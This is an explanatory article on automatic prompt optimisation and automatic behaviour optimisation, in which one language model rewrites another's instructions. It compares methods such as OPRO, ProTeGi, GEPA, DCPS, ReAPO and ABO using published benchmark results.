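# Automatic behaviour optimisation and prompt optimisation: using one language model to steer another

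## How one language model revises the instructions of another

Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for instructions that make a language model perform better on a task. A language model is a program that continues text, and the prompt is the text it receives, usually an instruction and a question, sometimes with a few worked examples. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers inside it that determine how it responds. Many of the strongest models run only on their makers' computers, so customers may be unable to change the weights, but anyone can change the prompt. Since about 2022, researchers have used a second language model to write the prompt. This model proposes wordings, receives the results and proposes new ones. Automatic behaviour optimisation, proposed in 2024, uses the same process but directs the second model to the steps that the first one carries out.

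The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict, so the practical way to judge a prompt is to test it. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested PaLM 2-L, a Google model, on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The model solved 71.8% of the problems when its answer began with "Let's think step by step." and 60.5% when it began with "Let's solve the problem together." Accuracy fell to 49.4% with "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", which combines the other two.

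### The optimiser, the target and the score

The optimiser is the model that writes the prompts, and the target model is the one that works from them. In *Are Large Language Models Good Prompt Optimizers?*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 as the optimiser and GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-70B-chat as targets. One model can also fill both roles, as GPT-4o-mini did in *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* by Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026). Yang and colleagues call the target the "scorer LLM", a term easily confused with the score function, which is separate.

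The score function turns the target's output into a number. For questions with known answers, it usually gives 1 if the output matches the answer and 0 otherwise. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, also considered a softer score, the logarithm of the probability that the target assigns to the correct answer. They hoped it would help distinguish a bad prompt from a slightly better one when both score near 0 on exact matches.

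Ma and colleagues write the goal of the search as a formula:

p* = argmax over p of E[ s(M, p, x, y) ]

M is the target model, x is an input such as a question, and y is the correct answer to it. A candidate prompt, p, can be any natural-language text. The function s scores M's output when M receives p and x. E is the expectation, in practice the average score over a set of example pairs (x, y). "Argmax over p" gives the prompt with the highest average score, called p*. M is constant because the search does not change the target's weights.

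Ma and colleagues take the average over a training set. Users want a high average on new questions, and Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) state the goal that way in *GEPA*, with a limit on how many times the search may run the target. Both versions of the problem are hard to solve with the usual numerical methods, which use calculus to find the direction in which to adjust a quantity. Someone who sees only the target's outputs cannot calculate such a direction for a sentence, and there are far too many sentences to try them all.

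### One round of the loop

The search starts with a few prompts written by a person or the optimiser. The target answers a set of examples with each prompt, and the score function scores the answers. The optimiser then writes revised prompts, which are tested in the same way, and the program keeps the highest-scoring prompts for the next round. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the scores stop rising. Ma and colleagues started from ten prompts, had the optimiser write two revisions of every surviving prompt in each round, kept five prompts at a time and ran ten rounds. Keeping several prompts instead of only the best one is called beam search, and it helps avoid settling on a prompt that scores well early but can't be improved much.

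In an example with invented numbers, the task is to count the objects in sentences like "I have a flute, two trumpets and a piano", and ten such sentences are available. The loop starts from prompts A, B and C and keeps two at a time.

| Prompt | Sentences answered correctly | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: Count the objects. | 1, 2, 5, 7, 9 | 0.5 |
| B: List each object with its quantity, then add. | 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.6 |
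| C: How many things are there? | 1, 5, 7, 9 | 0.4 |
| A2: Count the objects carefully. | 1, 2, 5, 7 | 0.4 |
| B2: List each object with its quantity, taking "a" or "an" as one, then add. | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 10 | 0.8 |

After the first three rows, the program drops C. The optimiser revises A into A2 and B into B2. Its input for B includes the four sentences that the target got wrong, and it adds a rule about "a" and "an". Of these four prompts, B2 and B score highest and go through to the next round. The score rises from 0.6 with B to 0.8 with B2 because the target newly gets sentences 4, 6 and 10 right and sentence 9 wrong.

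A rollout is one run of the target on one example. This round has used fifty, thirty for the initial prompts and twenty for the revisions. Computation is usually measured in rollouts. *AdaGEPA* (2026), for instance, counts its budget in pairs of prompt and example, however many requests to the model's provider each pair involves. The optimiser's own writing takes additional computation. To save rollouts, Zhou and colleagues first tried every candidate on a small subset of the examples, then did further runs only for the candidates that did well.

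Optimisers differ in how readily they accept a revision. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, distinguish naive selection, where the new prompt replaces the old one immediately, from validated selection, where it must first beat the old one on a separate set of examples. SkillOpt, one of two recent optimisers in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), takes the stricter approach and accepts an edit only if the score exceeds the best so far. It also stores rejected edits so that it is less likely to propose them again.

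### Training, development and test examples

A prompt may score well on ten examples because it happens to suit those ten, so researchers divide their examples into three sets. The optimiser works from errors made on the training examples. Development examples, which many papers call validation examples, are used to choose among the prompts it writes. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (2026) describes a set-up in which the optimiser never sees the development examples, so it cannot tailor a prompt to their answers. Researchers set aside the test examples, known as the held-out test set, until the prompt has been written and chosen.

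Krazius and colleagues used this division for each of six datasets, with 50 to 150 examples for training, the same number for validation, and 200 for testing. Their results show why the test examples are necessary. The optimised prompts were selected for their scores on the validation examples, but on the test examples they averaged between 74.0% and 74.25%, compared with 74.5% for plain, unoptimised instructions.

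The sets of examples are often small. Ma and colleagues had 50 examples per task for training and development together, so one more correct answer moved the score by two points. They tested on 200 examples for three tasks and 106 for the fourth. Their charts also plot, for each round, the highest test accuracy any prompt had reached so far. Picking out that prompt depends on the test answers, so a user without them might not have been able to identify it.

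Worked examples can also go in the target's own prompt, as demonstrations of how to do the task. A demonstration may give only a question and its answer, or it may include the reasoning in between, which is called chain of thought when a model writes it out before answering. The 2024 study *Teach Better or Show Smarter?* treats the search for good demonstrations as a branch of prompt optimisation, alongside the search for good instructions.

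### Three ways to revise a prompt

The optimiser's own instructions are in a text called the meta-prompt. Ma and colleagues sort revision methods into three kinds by what the meta-prompt contains and whether the optimiser must write a diagnosis.

In resampling, the optimiser is asked to reword the current prompt without changing its meaning. It is given no errors or scores, so any progress comes from the selection step afterwards. Zhou and colleagues published the early method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in 2022. Its basic form is generate-and-select: the optimiser infers candidate instructions from a few inputs and their correct outputs, and the program keeps the one that scores best. An iterative version added resampling around the leading candidates, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, and Zhou and colleagues left that version off by default.

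In explicit reflection, the optimiser first reads the current prompt with a sample of the target's errors and writes a diagnosis of what went wrong, then rewrites the prompt to address it. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) established this pattern with ProTeGi, the method they introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. Its optimiser describes the prompt's flaws based on four errors at a time, edits the prompt to correct each flaw, and then paraphrases the edited prompts, which adds some resampling. Pryzant and colleagues call the descriptions "gradients", after the quantity that guides numerical optimisation, but Melcer and colleagues later found that the analogy does not accurately explain how such methods behave.

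A model can diagnose errors sensibly and still write a poor new prompt, as an example in Ma and colleagues' appendix shows. The target, Llama-2-70B-chat, had to decide whether a walk ends where it began. It answered yes for "Turn around. Turn right. Take 5 steps. Take 2 steps.", which leaves the walker seven steps away. GPT-4 examined this and three other errors and suggested three possible causes: the target had misunderstood what counts as the starting point, had mishandled movement in two dimensions, or had misread phrases such as "turn right". GPT-4 then wrote a new prompt that defines forward as up, backward as down, left as left, and right as right. The new prompt gives no rule for turning, although the third diagnosis was about turns, and its fixed definition of forward is wrong for a walker who has just turned.

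In implicit reflection, the optimiser is given a meta-prompt that lists earlier prompts with their scores, sometimes with a few examples, and has to write a better prompt without first writing a diagnosis. In OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), a 2023 method by Yang and colleagues, the list holds the twenty best instructions so far, ordered from lowest to highest score, and the optimiser writes eight new ones at each step. PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of the GSM8K test problems using OPRO's best-known instruction, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

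Other papers classify these methods differently. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, group them by how many existing prompts go into a new one. This grouping accommodates crossover, a technique from evolutionary computing that combines parts of two parent prompts. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers*, separate optimisers that edit the current prompt, such as ProTeGi, from those that write a new one, such as APE and OPRO.

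### What "behaviour" means

Resampling and both kinds of reflection change the prompt and measure the score. The prompt affects the score through the target's behaviour, which includes the steps it writes out, the format of its answer, and dispositions visible in the output, such as a tendency to hedge or to agree with the user. Different behaviour can earn the same score. In the example of the flute, the two trumpets and the piano, one output might be "flute 1, trumpets 2, piano 1, total 4" and another just "4", and both earn full marks. Conversely, two prompts with hardly a word in common may both lead the target to write out the same list. A correct count can even score 0 if the rule accepts only answers in a particular format and the target doesn't use it.

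Ma and colleagues, of Fudan University and Tencent, introduced the term automatic behaviour optimisation in the same February 2024 paper. They write that existing methods optimise the prompt in order to affect the target's behaviour, whereas they aim to optimise the behaviour directly. Their optimiser therefore prescribes steps and repairs the step where the target fails, instead of looking for general faults in the prompt.

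"Directly" could mislead here, because this method also keeps the target's weights fixed and the optimiser can still work only with text. *Direct Behavior Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method in this line, and the same is true of it. The paper defines a behaviour as the complete sequence of actions or decisions that the target takes in response to a task, and represents each sequence with a demonstration in the prompt. The program then searches for the demonstration that gives the best results.

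## The case for improving the prompt text

Prompt optimisation produces text, which a person can edit by hand or move to another model. Agrawal and colleagues optimised prompts using Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, and then gave them unchanged to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, whose average score on six tasks rose from 53.0% to 62.0%. A good prompt may also let a cheap model replace an expensive one. Databricks, a software company that employs some of the researchers behind GEPA and has a commercial interest in the result, reports that the open model gpt-oss-120b with an optimised prompt beat Claude Opus 4.1 by about 3% on its business tasks and cost about 90 times less to serve.

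Supporters of prompt optimisation disagree about whether explicit reflection is worth its cost or whether generate-and-select does just as well.

### How GEPA works

GEPA (Genetic-Pareto), released in July 2025, is a leading method based on reflection. Agrawal and colleagues designed it to use information that reinforcement learning leaves unused. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely, and it usually reduces each rollout to a single number. But a rollout also produces a trace, a text record of the model's reasoning and its calls to tools such as a search engine. The scoring program may add more text, such as a compiler error. A language model can read all of this and may need only a few failures to suggest a useful rule.

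GEPA can optimise systems that contain several prompts. One of its test systems answers questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark in which each answer depends on more than one Wikipedia article. The target searches for articles, summarises them, writes a second search query and then answers. Each step is a module with its own prompt.

The program first scores the starting prompts on the whole validation set. Each round then has six steps:

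1. The program samples a parent from the prompts it has kept and picks one module to revise, taking the modules in turn.
2. The target runs with the parent's prompts on three training examples.
3. The optimiser receives the module's prompt, the traces, the scores and any written feedback. For HotpotQA, the feedback names the articles that the system still needed to find.
4. The optimiser rewrites the prompt. Its meta-prompt asks for facts specific to the task and for any general strategy that worked.
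5. The target runs on the same three examples with the new prompt. If the score does not improve, the program discards the revision.
6. If the score improves, the program adds the revision to its collection and scores it on the whole validation set.

The search ends when it has used up its rollouts, and the program returns the prompts with the highest average score on the validation set.

This process expanded the HotpotQA prompt for the second search, which began as "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The final version for GPT-4.1 mini notes that the first search often covers only one of the question's subjects, and instructs the target to look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region.

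### Why a prompt with a low average can survive

GEPA samples parents from a Pareto front, whereas beam search keeps the prompts with the best averages. This makes GEPA less likely to use all its rollouts on small changes to one idea. A prompt must have the best score so far on at least one validation example to be on the front. GEPA also removes any prompt if another does at least as well on every example and better on at least one, in which case the other prompt is said to dominate it. The numbers below are invented, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

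| Prompt | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Example 5 | Average | On the front? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | No |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | Yes |

The program keeps C, despite its having the lowest average, because only C solves example 5. It drops B because A solves every example that B solves, plus example 4. It then picks the next parent at random, in proportion to the number of examples on which each prompt has the top score. A has the top score on four examples and C on two, so the program picks A two thirds of the time and C one third. A beam search that kept the two prompts with the best averages would have kept A and B, and lost whatever in C's wording solved example 5.

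Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule separately, using Qwen3 8B on four tasks. The average score rose by 12.4 points with the Pareto front, 6.1 points when the program always revised the best prompt, and 5.1 points with beam search. In all three versions, the optimiser reflected on errors, so about half of GEPA's gain on these tasks depended on how it chose which prompt to revise.

GEPA has an optional step called Merge, which combines modules from two prompts that descend from the same ancestor but have improved in different places. It raised the average gain on six tasks from 12.2 to 13.3 points with GPT-4.1 mini, but lowered it from 9.6 to 7.2 points with Qwen3 8B.

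### Comparisons with reinforcement learning and MIPROv2

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. They also compared GEPA with MIPROv2, a prompt optimiser that writes candidate instructions and demonstrations, then uses a statistical model of earlier scores to choose which combination to test next.

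The tasks besides HotpotQA were IFBench, which tests whether the system follows exact rules about its output; HoVer, where it must find the articles needed to check a claim; PUPA, where it must get help from an outside model without revealing private details; and two mathematics benchmarks, AIME-2025 and LiveBench-Math. The table gives Qwen3 8B's test scores as percentages.

| Task | Starting prompt | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
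|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by 19 at most, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. The 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA had found its final prompt after 678 rollouts, while GRPO used 24,000, as it did on every task. Counting the full budgets in the table, GEPA used about a sixth as many rollouts as GRPO. GRPO won on AIME-2025 by 6 points, a difference of fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

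The comparison favours GEPA because the GRPO runs were short. Agrawal and colleagues used 24,000 rollouts but note that recent projects have used up to hundreds of thousands, so a longer run might have done better. They also trained only a small set of added weights in the main experiments, although GEPA had a similar lead on a version of HoVer for which they trained all the weights. The results therefore support prompt optimisation most strongly where rollouts are expensive or few.

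MIPROv2 had almost the same number of rollouts as GEPA, but its average gain over the starting prompts was 2.6 points with Qwen3 8B and 5.6 with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 9.6 and 12.2 for GEPA. GEPA's lead is less clear on other tasks. *PrefPO* (2026), which introduces a rival optimiser, compares all three methods on nine reasoning tasks with ten runs each. MIPROv2 came first on three tasks, GEPA on two and PrefPO on four, and PrefPO's and GEPA's averages were half a point apart.

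GEPA also needs a certain number of rollouts before it can improve a prompt. It uses most of them for validation, because it scores every promising revision on the full validation set. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), 15 of 21 GEPA runs with a limit of 250 calls returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. With a limit of 1,000 calls, 5% of runs did.

### The case for generating and selecting

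An optimiser that reflects on errors also writes many prompts and keeps the best, so its gains might come mostly from the number of attempts. Suppose one in twenty prompts is good when the optimiser writes them without seeing errors. A batch of 20 then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of containing at least one good prompt. If reflection doubles the share of good prompts to one in ten, the chance rises to 88% (1 − 0.9^20). An optimiser without reflection can also reach 88% by writing 41 prompts. In this example, reflection is worthwhile only if it takes less compute than writing and testing 21 more prompts.

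Ma and colleagues compared five methods of revising prompts. All five used the same beam search and the same way of producing starting prompts, so only the revision step differed. GPT-4 wrote the prompts for both target models. The four tasks, taken from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, were counting objects, deciding whether a walk ends where it began, recognising sarcasm, and choosing the question that fits a given answer.

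Of the five methods, iterative APE used resampling and OPRO used implicit reflection. The other three used explicit reflection: ProTeGi; PromptAgent, which adds more expert advice to the diagnosis; and APO-Sum, a variant by Ma and colleagues that summarises the causes of error and rewrites the prompt in one step. Resampling did about as well as explicit reflection on many tasks and generally better than OPRO. PromptAgent and APO-Sum did not notably improve on ProTeGi, although their reflection is more elaborate.

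Ma and colleagues used the same search for every method, so PromptAgent ran without the tree search it was designed for, and OPRO had 10 rounds instead of its usual 200. They also plotted only the best of three runs for each method. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the revision step alone, but weaker evidence about the complete methods.

Ma and colleagues also tested using reflection for one or two rounds and then switching to resampling. On most tasks, the better of these two combinations beat either method alone. Reflection seems to have added useful content in the early rounds, and resampling then found wording that suited the target better.

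Later work also attributes much of the improvement to selecting among prompts. *SAGE* (2026) interprets the experiments of Melcer and colleagues as showing that gains come from exploring many prompts and validating them. It also cites a 2024 finding that a random search for demonstrations outperformed the best methods for optimising instructions. *SAGE* suggests that good prompts are common enough for a simple search to find one.

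Zhou and Cheng (2026), in *What Should the Reflector See?*, found more benefit from looking at errors. Their optimiser gained 8.0 points on average over five datasets when it was given only failures, and 1.4 points when it was given no examples. However, the version without examples also skipped a quick test that the other version used to screen its prompts. With that test added, the version without examples gained about 4.5 points.

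### An audit of newer optimisers

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, tested whether generate-and-select could match newer, more complicated optimisers. Chen's method, Demonstration-Conditioned Prompt Search (DCPS), adapts APE. In each round, the program picks a few training examples at random and shows them to the prompt-writing model, which proposes a prompt. The program scores the prompt on a fixed sample of validation examples and keeps it if it beats the best score so far. The prompt-writing model receives no errors or diagnoses and does not revise earlier prompts.

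The word "demonstration" in DCPS's name refers to the examples shown to the prompt writer. The target receives only the resulting prompt, unless the writer copies an example into it. If the target also saw the examples, they could raise its score directly, and it would be unclear how much the instructions had helped.

Chen first examined StablePrompt, which uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Removing this training changed average scores on two groups of classification tasks by no more than 0.4 points and cut the cost to about a third, because the simpler version could run on cheaper hardware. The trained version still scored 2.3 points higher on a group of text-generation tasks and 1.8 points higher on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects.

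Chen then compared DCPS with GEPA on the six tasks that Agrawal and colleagues had used. Scores are again in per cent.

| Task | GEPA, GPT-4.1 mini | DCPS, GPT-4.1 mini | GEPA, Qwen3 8B | DCPS, Qwen3 8B | GEPA's rollouts | DCPS's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.0 | 59.0 | 63.3 | 61.3 | 6,871 | 1,020 |
| LiveBench-Math | 64.2 | 59.5 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 1,839 | 620 |
| AIME-2025 | 48.0 | 48.0 | 59.3 | 55.3 | 1,839 | 320 |
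| IFBench | 49.8 | 51.5 | 40.7 | 43.9 | 3,593 | 620 |
| PUPA | 90.1 | 94.1 | 87.6 | 90.0 | 2,426 | 920 |
| HoVer | 49.7 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 56.7 | 7,051 | 7,068 |
| Average | 61.1 | 61.1 | 62.5 | 62.1 | 3,936 | 1,761 |

The average scores are equal for GPT-4.1 mini and almost equal for Qwen3 8B. DCPS used 55% fewer rollouts than GEPA on average, and with GPT-4.1 mini it cost an average of $7.70 per task, compared with $11.34. These scores are comparable only with each other, because even with unoptimised prompts, Chen measured 47.3% for Qwen3 8B on AIME-2025, where Agrawal and colleagues had measured 27.3%.

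GEPA kept its advantage on HotpotQA and LiveBench-Math with both models, and on AIME-2025 with Qwen3 8B. These tasks take several steps of reasoning or searching, so a trace might help the optimiser find the step that failed. Chen considers this plausible, but the experiment removed all of GEPA's special features together, so it does not show which one mattered. DCPS did better on IFBench and PUPA, where the target mainly has to follow a precise rule.

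HoVer has a large effect on the averages. With GPT-4.1 mini, DCPS scored 45.7% on it using 620 rollouts. Chen then raised the number of rollouts to match GEPA's and reported the new score, 54.7%. With the earlier score, DCPS would have averaged 59.6%, 1.5 points below GEPA. On the other five tasks with GPT-4.1 mini, DCPS averaged one point less than GEPA and used about a fifth as many rollouts. That is still a good trade-off for many users, though a less striking result than a tie.

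More attempts did not always close the remaining gaps. With 6,120 rollouts on HotpotQA, DCPS rose to 63.7% with GPT-4.1 mini but made no progress with Qwen3 8B. On LiveBench-Math, tripling the budget raised the validation score but lowered the test score. The calculation with 20 and 41 prompts assumes that testing can identify a good prompt, and here it apparently could not. Each score in the comparison also comes from a single run, so Chen does not base a ranking on differences of a few points.

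### Tool-using agents as optimisers

DCPS removes reflection and keeps the search. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite change. Its optimiser, ReAPO, is a ReAct agent, a language model that alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The tools let it inspect the target system, run that system on the training examples, look at individual results and edit the prompts.

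In each round, ReAPO runs the target on the whole training set and examines up to 15 of the worst results. It sorts the errors by type, works out which module's prompt is probably responsible, and revises that prompt. If the score falls, it normally goes back to the previous version. It uses no Pareto front or separate validation set, and usually stops after five rounds of revision.

With GPT-4.1 mini as both optimiser and target, ReAPO performed about as well as GEPA on five of the same six tasks and slightly worse on PUPA (91.4% against 93.0%). It used 4,512 rollouts in total and cost $17.40, compared with 23,619 rollouts and $64.50 for GEPA. When GPT-5 was the optimiser and GPT-4.1 mini the target, ReAPO was clearly ahead on HoVer, AIME-2025 and PUPA. UiPath, which sells agent software, funded the work and employs all its authors.

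Dumitrescu and colleagues also tested how much the error analysis contributes. They removed the tools for examining results, so that the optimiser received only the overall score after each round. GPT-4.1 mini then failed to improve the HotpotQA prompt, and the score was 39.3% instead of 68.5%. GPT-5 did almost as well on this task without the tools, reaching 66.8% instead of 68.2%.

The results for GPT-5 were different on some of UiPath's business tasks. Its prompts for a meeting scheduler scored 71.1% with the tools but only 36.1% without them, which was lower than the starting prompt's 51.4%. On a task of writing SQL database queries, removing the tools lowered the score by less than one point. Dumitrescu and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 knows enough about familiar tasks to write good instructions without studying errors, but has to learn about an unfamiliar task from the results.

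These findings seem to conflict with Chen's. Without any error analysis, DCPS raised GPT-4.1 mini's score on HotpotQA from 36.1% to 59.0%, while ReAPO without its analysis tools made no progress with the same model. But the prompt writer in DCPS was given training examples and 20 attempts, whereas the restricted ReAPO was given only overall scores and five attempts. An optimiser probably needs some information about an unfamiliar task, and ordinary examples may provide much of what a diagnosis would.

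Keeping only one line of revisions can also hurt performance. In an insurance claim lookup task, ReAPO added an early instruction for the target to return its answer as plain text, although the system accepted only answers submitted through a tool. Later revisions kept the mistake, and ReAPO scored 80.2%, compared with 90.3% for GEPA. A method that stores several prompts can continue from one without the faulty instruction.

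Another agent-based optimiser, described in *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), searches even less. It analyses a fixed set of past runs once and infers a better prompt from the patterns it finds, without testing a series of revisions on new rollouts.

### How much there is to improve

A new prompt, however it is written, can help only if the old one was limiting the target model's performance. *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026) reports no statistically significant gain in accuracy from structured prompt search on the strongest reasoning models. Six ways of optimising the prompt tied on 190 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test covering many subjects. A prompt can correct how a model approaches a task, but it cannot make up for missing knowledge, which requires a larger model or a way to look things up.

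The gains can be large when the starting prompt is poor, as *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* notes from the results of several optimisers. Reflection may also matter most in such cases. In *ESPO* (2026), every optimiser started from deliberately weak prompts, including one that told the target model to lean towards "negative" when classifying tweets. These prompts averaged 31.1% over seven datasets. COPRO, which does not use reflection, raised the average to 50.9%, while two reflective methods, GEPA and the paper's own ESPO, raised it to 70.9% and 74.7% respectively. Adding demonstrations without changing the misleading instructions lowered the average slightly, to 29.7%.

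## The case for optimising the target's behaviour directly

A prompt can sometimes help the target work around a weak skill, though it cannot supply knowledge that the target lacks. Llama-2-70B-chat, one of Ma and colleagues' targets, often made mistakes when it added up a list of numbers in one line, but did much better when it added them one at a time. Automatic behaviour optimisation (ABO) is meant to find changes like this.

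Ma and colleagues proposed ABO because they had concluded that, in reflective prompt optimisation, the optimiser often misjudges why the target failed and the target often does not follow its new instructions. ABO therefore asks the optimiser a narrower question about the errors and gives the target an example of the instructions in use.

### The four steps of the method

ABO uses the same beam search as the other methods that Ma and colleagues compared, again with GPT-4 as the optimiser. It differs in what GPT-4 writes:

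1. GPT-4 writes each prompt as a series of steps.
2. It adds a demonstration to each prompt: a sample question with an answer that carries out every step exactly as described.
3. When the target makes errors, GPT-4 finds the step at which each answer went wrong and breaks it down into smaller steps.
4. It rewrites the demonstration to follow the new steps.

The first two steps produce the starting prompts, which Ma and colleagues label Step 0. The last two steps make up a round of revision. Ma and colleagues ran two rounds, and they label the results Step 1 and Step 2.

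The third step changes the optimiser's task. In ProTeGi, the optimiser must give three reasons why the prompt could have led to the errors, which encourages it to guess what the target misunderstood. In ABO, it must identify the step where the target went wrong and then suggest three ways to break that step down. The target writes out its working, so the optimiser can look for the mistake there.

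ABO's demonstration works through the prompt's own steps to make the target more likely to carry them out, whereas a chain-of-thought demonstration usually shows one way to solve a problem, whether or not the instructions mention it.

### A running count in place of a sum

Ma and colleagues illustrate the method with object counting on Llama-2-70B-chat. One starting prompt had five steps: read the text, note the quantity of each item, keep track of the items, add up the quantities, and give the answer in a set format. Its demonstration counted seven kinds of instrument and ended with a sum on one line, 1 + 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 11. The target scored 42.5% with this prompt.

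One question was about three bananas, three plums, three apples, a grape and a peach. Llama-2-70B-chat noted every quantity correctly, then wrote 3 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 10 instead of 11. GPT-4 examined two errors, traced both to the fourth step, and suggested adding each quantity to a running total.

The revised prompt tells the target to start from zero and add one item at a time. Its demonstration counts the instruments this way: 0 + 1 = 1, 1 + 5 = 6, and so on up to 11. With this prompt, the target worked through the fruit question as 0 + 3 = 3, 3 + 3 = 6, 6 + 3 = 9, 9 + 1 = 10, 10 + 1 = 11. Its score on the whole test rose to 86.0%.

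The best prompt from the second round scored 88.5%. Its demonstration is a question about how many vegetables are in a list that also includes a trombone, a drum and a flute. The running count is 1 at the garlic and 2 at the potato, stays at 2 for the trombone, and reaches 8 at the cabbage.

The written steps of this prompt are less precise than its demonstration. The steps are to keep track of the counting and then to "sum up all the individual counts", which is the operation that had failed before. Only the demonstration shows the count rising item by item, so the total is already there to copy at the summing step.

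GPT-3.5-Turbo had less trouble with sums, and its best prompt for the same task has eleven steps, including several for sorting the items into relevant and irrelevant ones and checking the result. Its demonstration still adds 1 and 2 on a single line. Ma and colleagues argue that ABO finds the behaviour that best fits what each target can do. These two prompts are consistent with that, although the two searches could also have produced different prompts by chance.

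### Results

Ma and colleagues compared ABO with three other approaches. The first, zero-shot chain of thought, instructs the target to reason step by step, without an example. The second, few-shot chain of thought, gives the target three worked examples written by people. The third uses the best results from their earlier experiments with ProTeGi and its variants. Most of these results came from using reflection first and resampling afterwards, and Ma and colleagues note that a longer search could have improved them.

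The scores for Llama-2-70B-chat are test accuracies in per cent. "Navigate" is the task of deciding whether a walk ends where it began.

| Method | Object counting | Navigate | Sarcasm | Question selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 42.5 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 69.5 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 50.5 | 72.0 | 54.7 | 71.5 |
| Best prompt optimisation | 45.5 | 66.0 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
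| ABO, Step 0 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 59.4 | 70.5 |
| ABO, Step 1 | 86.0 | 84.5 | 81.1 | 78.5 |
| ABO, Step 2 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 79.3 | 81.0 |
| ABO without the demonstration | 38.5 | 62.5 | 67.0 | 68.0 |

ABO's score on object counting was almost twice that of the best prompt optimisation, and on Navigate it was 23 points higher. The gains were smaller on the two tasks that depend on understanding language. On sarcasm, for example, ABO answered eight more of the 106 questions correctly. Most of the improvement came in the first round.

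The results for GPT-3.5-Turbo follow.

| Method | Object counting | Navigate | Sarcasm | Question selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 69.5 | 58.0 | 70.8 | 79.5 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 98.5 | 92.5 | 64.2 | 86.0 |
| Best prompt optimisation | 75.5 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 81.5 |
| ABO, Step 0 | 89.5 | 81.0 | 69.7 | 74.0 |
| ABO, Step 1 | 93.5 | 96.5 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| ABO, Step 2 | 97.5 | 98.5 | 76.4 | 90.5 |
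| ABO without the demonstration | 43.0 | 64.0 | 54.7 | 70.0 |

ABO again beat the best prompt optimisation on every task, but three examples written by people scored slightly higher than ABO on object counting, at 98.5% against 97.5%. With Llama-2-70B-chat, the same kind of examples reached only 50.5% on that task. On sarcasm, the human examples lowered both models' scores below those from zero-shot chain of thought, while ABO raised them to about 80%.

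### What produced the gain

Ma and colleagues attribute ABO's results to the refined behaviour rather than the mere presence of a demonstration. They cite the results at Step 0, where every prompt already includes a demonstration. With Llama-2-70B-chat, Step 0 averaged 59.9% over the four tasks, about the same as zero-shot chain of thought. Two rounds of revision raised the average to 84.5%, so the presence of a demonstration does not by itself explain this model's higher score.

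The starting steps and demonstrations did more for GPT-3.5-Turbo, accounting for more than half of its gain on object counting and Navigate. On object counting, the score rose from 69.5% with zero-shot chain of thought to 89.5% at Step 0 and 97.5% at Step 2, so 20 of the 28 points came before GPT-4 had repaired anything. On Navigate, 23 of the 40.5 points came before any repairs.

The last row of each table comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to measure what it contributes. Ma and colleagues deleted the demonstrations from the best ABO prompts and added two commands to follow the instructions strictly. Accuracy on object counting fell from 88.5% to 38.5% with Llama-2-70B-chat and from 97.5% to 43.0% with GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each model, the remaining instructions did worse than zero-shot chain of thought on three of the four tasks.

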